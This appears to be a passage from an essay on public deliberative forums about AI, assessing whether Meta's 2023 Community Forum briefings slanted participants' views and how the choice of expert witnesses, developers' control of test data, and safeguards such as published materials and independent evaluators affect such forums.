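The share of participants with a positive view of AI rose in every country during the 2023 forum. Broxmeyer lists this rise among the key findings in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Meta's own account of the forum. She also reports that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%" on some questions, and takes the changes as a sign that people understood the proposals and trade-offs better. In the report by Chang and colleagues, Germans improved by 20.5 points on the quiz question about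 hallucinations. If her figure comes from that question, it measures how many people learned a definition rather than how many changed their perspective.

The rise in favorable views could equally come from corrected pessimism or a slanted briefing. Some people may also have warmed to AI because they had just tried it, since the share of participants who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7.3 to 12.3 points between the two surveys. The table of favorable views gives no figures for the control group, which makes it hard to rule out outside causes.

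Some changes in participants' beliefs about AI were favorable to it, and others were critical. Across the four countries, approval rose most for the criticism that chatbots replicate biases in the data they learned from. It rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. In Germany, approval rose most for a statement about privacy and data security. A briefing that hid chatbots' faults would probably not have had this effect.

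On the other hand, participants became less likely to agree that chatbots would make students lose the ability to think critically. Agreement fell by 0.7 points in the United States and 7.1 in Brazil. Participants became more likely to agree that people would feel less lonely with chatbots, by as much as 10.6 points in Spain. Nobody could have known in 2023 whether these predictions were right, so participants who became more optimistic were not simply correcting a mistake. They may have heard good arguments for optimism, or heard mainly from optimists.

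The forum on AI glasses is some evidence against a general slant toward the sponsor. Meta sells such glasses, yet opposition to glasses that always process and record rose sharply. An advisory committee had vetted that forum's materials too, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026).

A better quiz would help to show whether a briefing has corrected people's mistakes or slanted their views. Suppose that, before the event, most participants believe that the chatbot makes harmful errors in 5% of its answers and that the company deletes conversations after 30 days. The error rate is actually 1%, and the company keeps conversations for three years. A balanced briefing would correct both mistakes, but a slanted one could correct only the mistake about errors and still raise the average quiz score. So the quiz needs questions about mistakes that make AI look worse than it is and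 about mistakes that make it look better, and someone who has not seen the briefing should choose the questions. If people improve only on the questions whose correct answers make the company look better, the briefing is probably slanted.

The organizers could also give randomly chosen groups different briefings, one approved by the usual committee and one written by critics of the company. Independent checkers would confirm that every statement in both was true. Both would correct the most common mistakes, but their writers would decide what else to include. The invented figures below show how the share of participants with a favorable view might change.

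| Main cause of the rise | Committee's briefing | Critics' briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected mistakes | +5 points | +4 points |
| Slant in the committee's choice of material | +5 points | −6 points |

The lower row would show that the authors' choices matter a great deal, but not which authors chose better, since the critics might have slanted theirs. The organizers could measure the effect of trying the product by giving a third group a chatbot for the weekend and no briefing. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests an AI forum this way.

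### How organizers choose witnesses

Roberts and colleagues rank five ways of choosing the experts whom participants hear. The least desirable is for the sponsor to recommend them. It is somewhat better for an oversight panel to recommend them, and better again for the participants to decide how the organizers should look for them. Participants have still more control if they pick from a list of willing candidates, and the most if they name the people they want to hear. Meta's 2023 forum, where many experts came from the advisory committee, would rank second from the bottom.

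Practical problems often prevent organizers from doing better. Roberts and colleagues studied three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland in 2013 and 2014, with 47 members altogether. An oversight board chose the candidate witnesses, and the organizers had to approach 25 people to get seven. One of the seven was a board member who stepped in because the organizers could find nobody else. All seven were men. The three who argued for wind farms all worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body.

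Each jury also had one "neutral" witness, who explained the background. The jurors found him helpful but doubted that he was neutral, and another witness complained that nobody was there to cross-examine him. In interviews, the witnesses generally considered their own evidence sound and other people's unreliable. One thought it unfair to put industry representatives next to voluntary groups, because the groups could not match their "slick presentations". The organizers had asked to see the witnesses' slides in advance, but none sent any. Having an oversight board therefore does not guarantee that anyone has checked what participants will hear.

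The jurors seem to have coped fairly well. Their questions and discussions focused more on facts and on clarifying what the witnesses meant than on emotional reactions. But several wanted more time, and they could question only the witnesses who had been invited.

Two South Australian juries that considered the state's role in the nuclear industry in 2016 had much more choice of witnesses. The first, with 50 members, chose from 85 people who had sent evidence to an official inquiry. The second, with 350 members, chose from a list of 200 candidates. A group of interested parties had suggested 160 of them, and the jurors had added the other 40.

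Participants who choose their own witnesses may not know enough at the start to say whom they need to hear, and they may pick people who already agree with them. Some juries have addressed this by letting organizers choose the witnesses for the first day and jurors choose the rest. That is harder in a weekend online forum because there is less time. The South Australian juries met for four days and five and a half days.

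If the organizers choose the experts, they can at least explain how. Roberts et al. (2022), in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, found no detailed and transparent account of how organizers identify experts or appoint the people who oversee them.

The choice of experts does not always determine the result. In March 2021, researchers in Finland brought 70 people together online to discuss COVID-19 restrictions. Half questioned two health experts on the first day, then a legal expert and a social scientist on the second. The other half questioned the same experts in the opposite order. After a day with the health experts, people were more supportive of clear orders over recommendations. But they moved back after hearing the other pair, and by the end the order had made no detectable difference.

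This is reassuring about the order in which people hear experts, though 70 people are too few to reveal a modest effect. It is less reassuring about forums that leave one side out, because all the participants in Finland eventually heard both pairs of experts. They also wrote their own questions, which may have limited the experts' control over the discussion. If the event had ended after the first day, the half that met the health experts would have given a different answer about orders and recommendations.

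Newig, in *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens’ Assemblies?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a review of 92 studies. Experts influence what participants recommend, but whether that influence is excessive depends on the design. Excessive influence is more likely when time is short, the subject is highly technical, and the organizers choose experts from a narrow range or do not explain how they chose them. Participants show more independent judgment when they have plenty of time, competing experts and neutral facilitators. Meta's 2023 forum had competing experts, but its subject was technical, it lasted a single weekend, and the public could not identify the members of its committee.

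### What only the developer knows

Even a well-chosen expert may not have the facts about an AI system. People who objected to a Scottish wind farm could stand near a turbine and measure the noise. Critics of a chatbot can send it 5,000 questions about doses and count the errors, but the developer holds much of the other evidence, including real users' conversations and complaints, internal test results and the model it plans to release next.

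Suppose a developer has run two tests of a chatbot. When pharmacists wrote the questions, 1% of the chatbot's answers contained a harmful error. When the questions came from real conversations, with misspelled drug names and no mention of the patient's age, the rate was 3%. The briefing reports only the 1% figure and describes that test correctly. An advisory committee can confirm the figure, but it has no particular reason to ask about a test it has never heard of. The woman whose ratio is 50 would want the chatbot to answer at 1% and refuse at 3%.

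The effect on the participants is the same even if the developer isn't hiding anything. It may think the pharmacists' questions make a fairer test, or it may have promised users it would keep their conversations private.

Critics are at a further disadvantage when they appear as witnesses. If someone asks how often users follow a wrong answer, the company's expert may have a figure, while the critic can only say she doesn't know. Roberts and colleagues found that a witness's ability to answer questions affected how truthful jurors thought the witness was. Participants may therefore trust the critic less because the company has not shared its data.

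Frequent updates make this worse. An outside researcher may need months to test a chatbot properly, by which time the developer may have replaced it. The developer can then reply, perhaps truthfully, that the new version is much better, and nobody else will have had time to check.

When the negotiators of the US drinking-water rules lacked data, they could propose a rule requiring large suppliers to collect it. A company-sponsored forum has no such power over the company, so it depends on what the company agrees to share.

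### What the safeguards can do

A critic on the advisory committee can notice a one-sided comparison, such as a briefing that compares the chatbot only with bad websites. But a committee that can only correct the text cannot restore a proposal that the sponsor left out. Critics need to be able to add proposals and arguments, and to publish their objections if the organizers refuse. Without those powers, a critic has good reason to refuse to join, because her name would make the briefing look more balanced than it is.

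Another safeguard is to let each side write its own brief, so that neither relies on the sponsor to present its case. All the Scottish witnesses disliked the format of one speaker for and one against, mostly because a complicated issue has more than two sides. But Roberts and colleagues cite research on deliberative polls in which participants felt freer to think for themselves once they learned that the experts disagreed. Critics would probably need money to match a company's presentation, but five of the seven Scottish witnesses thought that witnesses should not be paid, and one said that payment compromises a person's position.

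Publishing the materials lets people outside the forum look for omissions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab did this for a deliberation on a Colorado law about AI systems that make decisions in areas such as housing and health care. Its web page has the briefing materials next to the final report, so a reader who doubts a result can see what the participants read. Publishing a briefing a few weeks before the event would be even more useful, because the organizers could fix mistakes before the participants met.

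Witnesses chosen by the participants can raise subjects that the sponsor would prefer to avoid. But these witnesses, critics on the committee and readers of the published briefing can't reveal the second dose test unless the developer tells them about it.

Independent evaluators could find it if the developer lets them see its full list of tests, run new ones and publish the results without its approval. An evaluator who sees only the tests the developer selects is in much the same position as the committee. An evaluator who depends on the developer for future paid work also has a reason to be lenient. The participants could help by saying what they want tested, as they would in a process that alternates between analysis and deliberation.

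If the developer refuses access, the organizers can report the refusal in the briefing and let participants draw their own conclusions. They can also ask participants what they would want at each of several possible error rates, so that participants don't have to trust the developer's figure. An outsider would still need access to the chatbot's real error rate to check that the developer had followed the answer participants gave for that rate.
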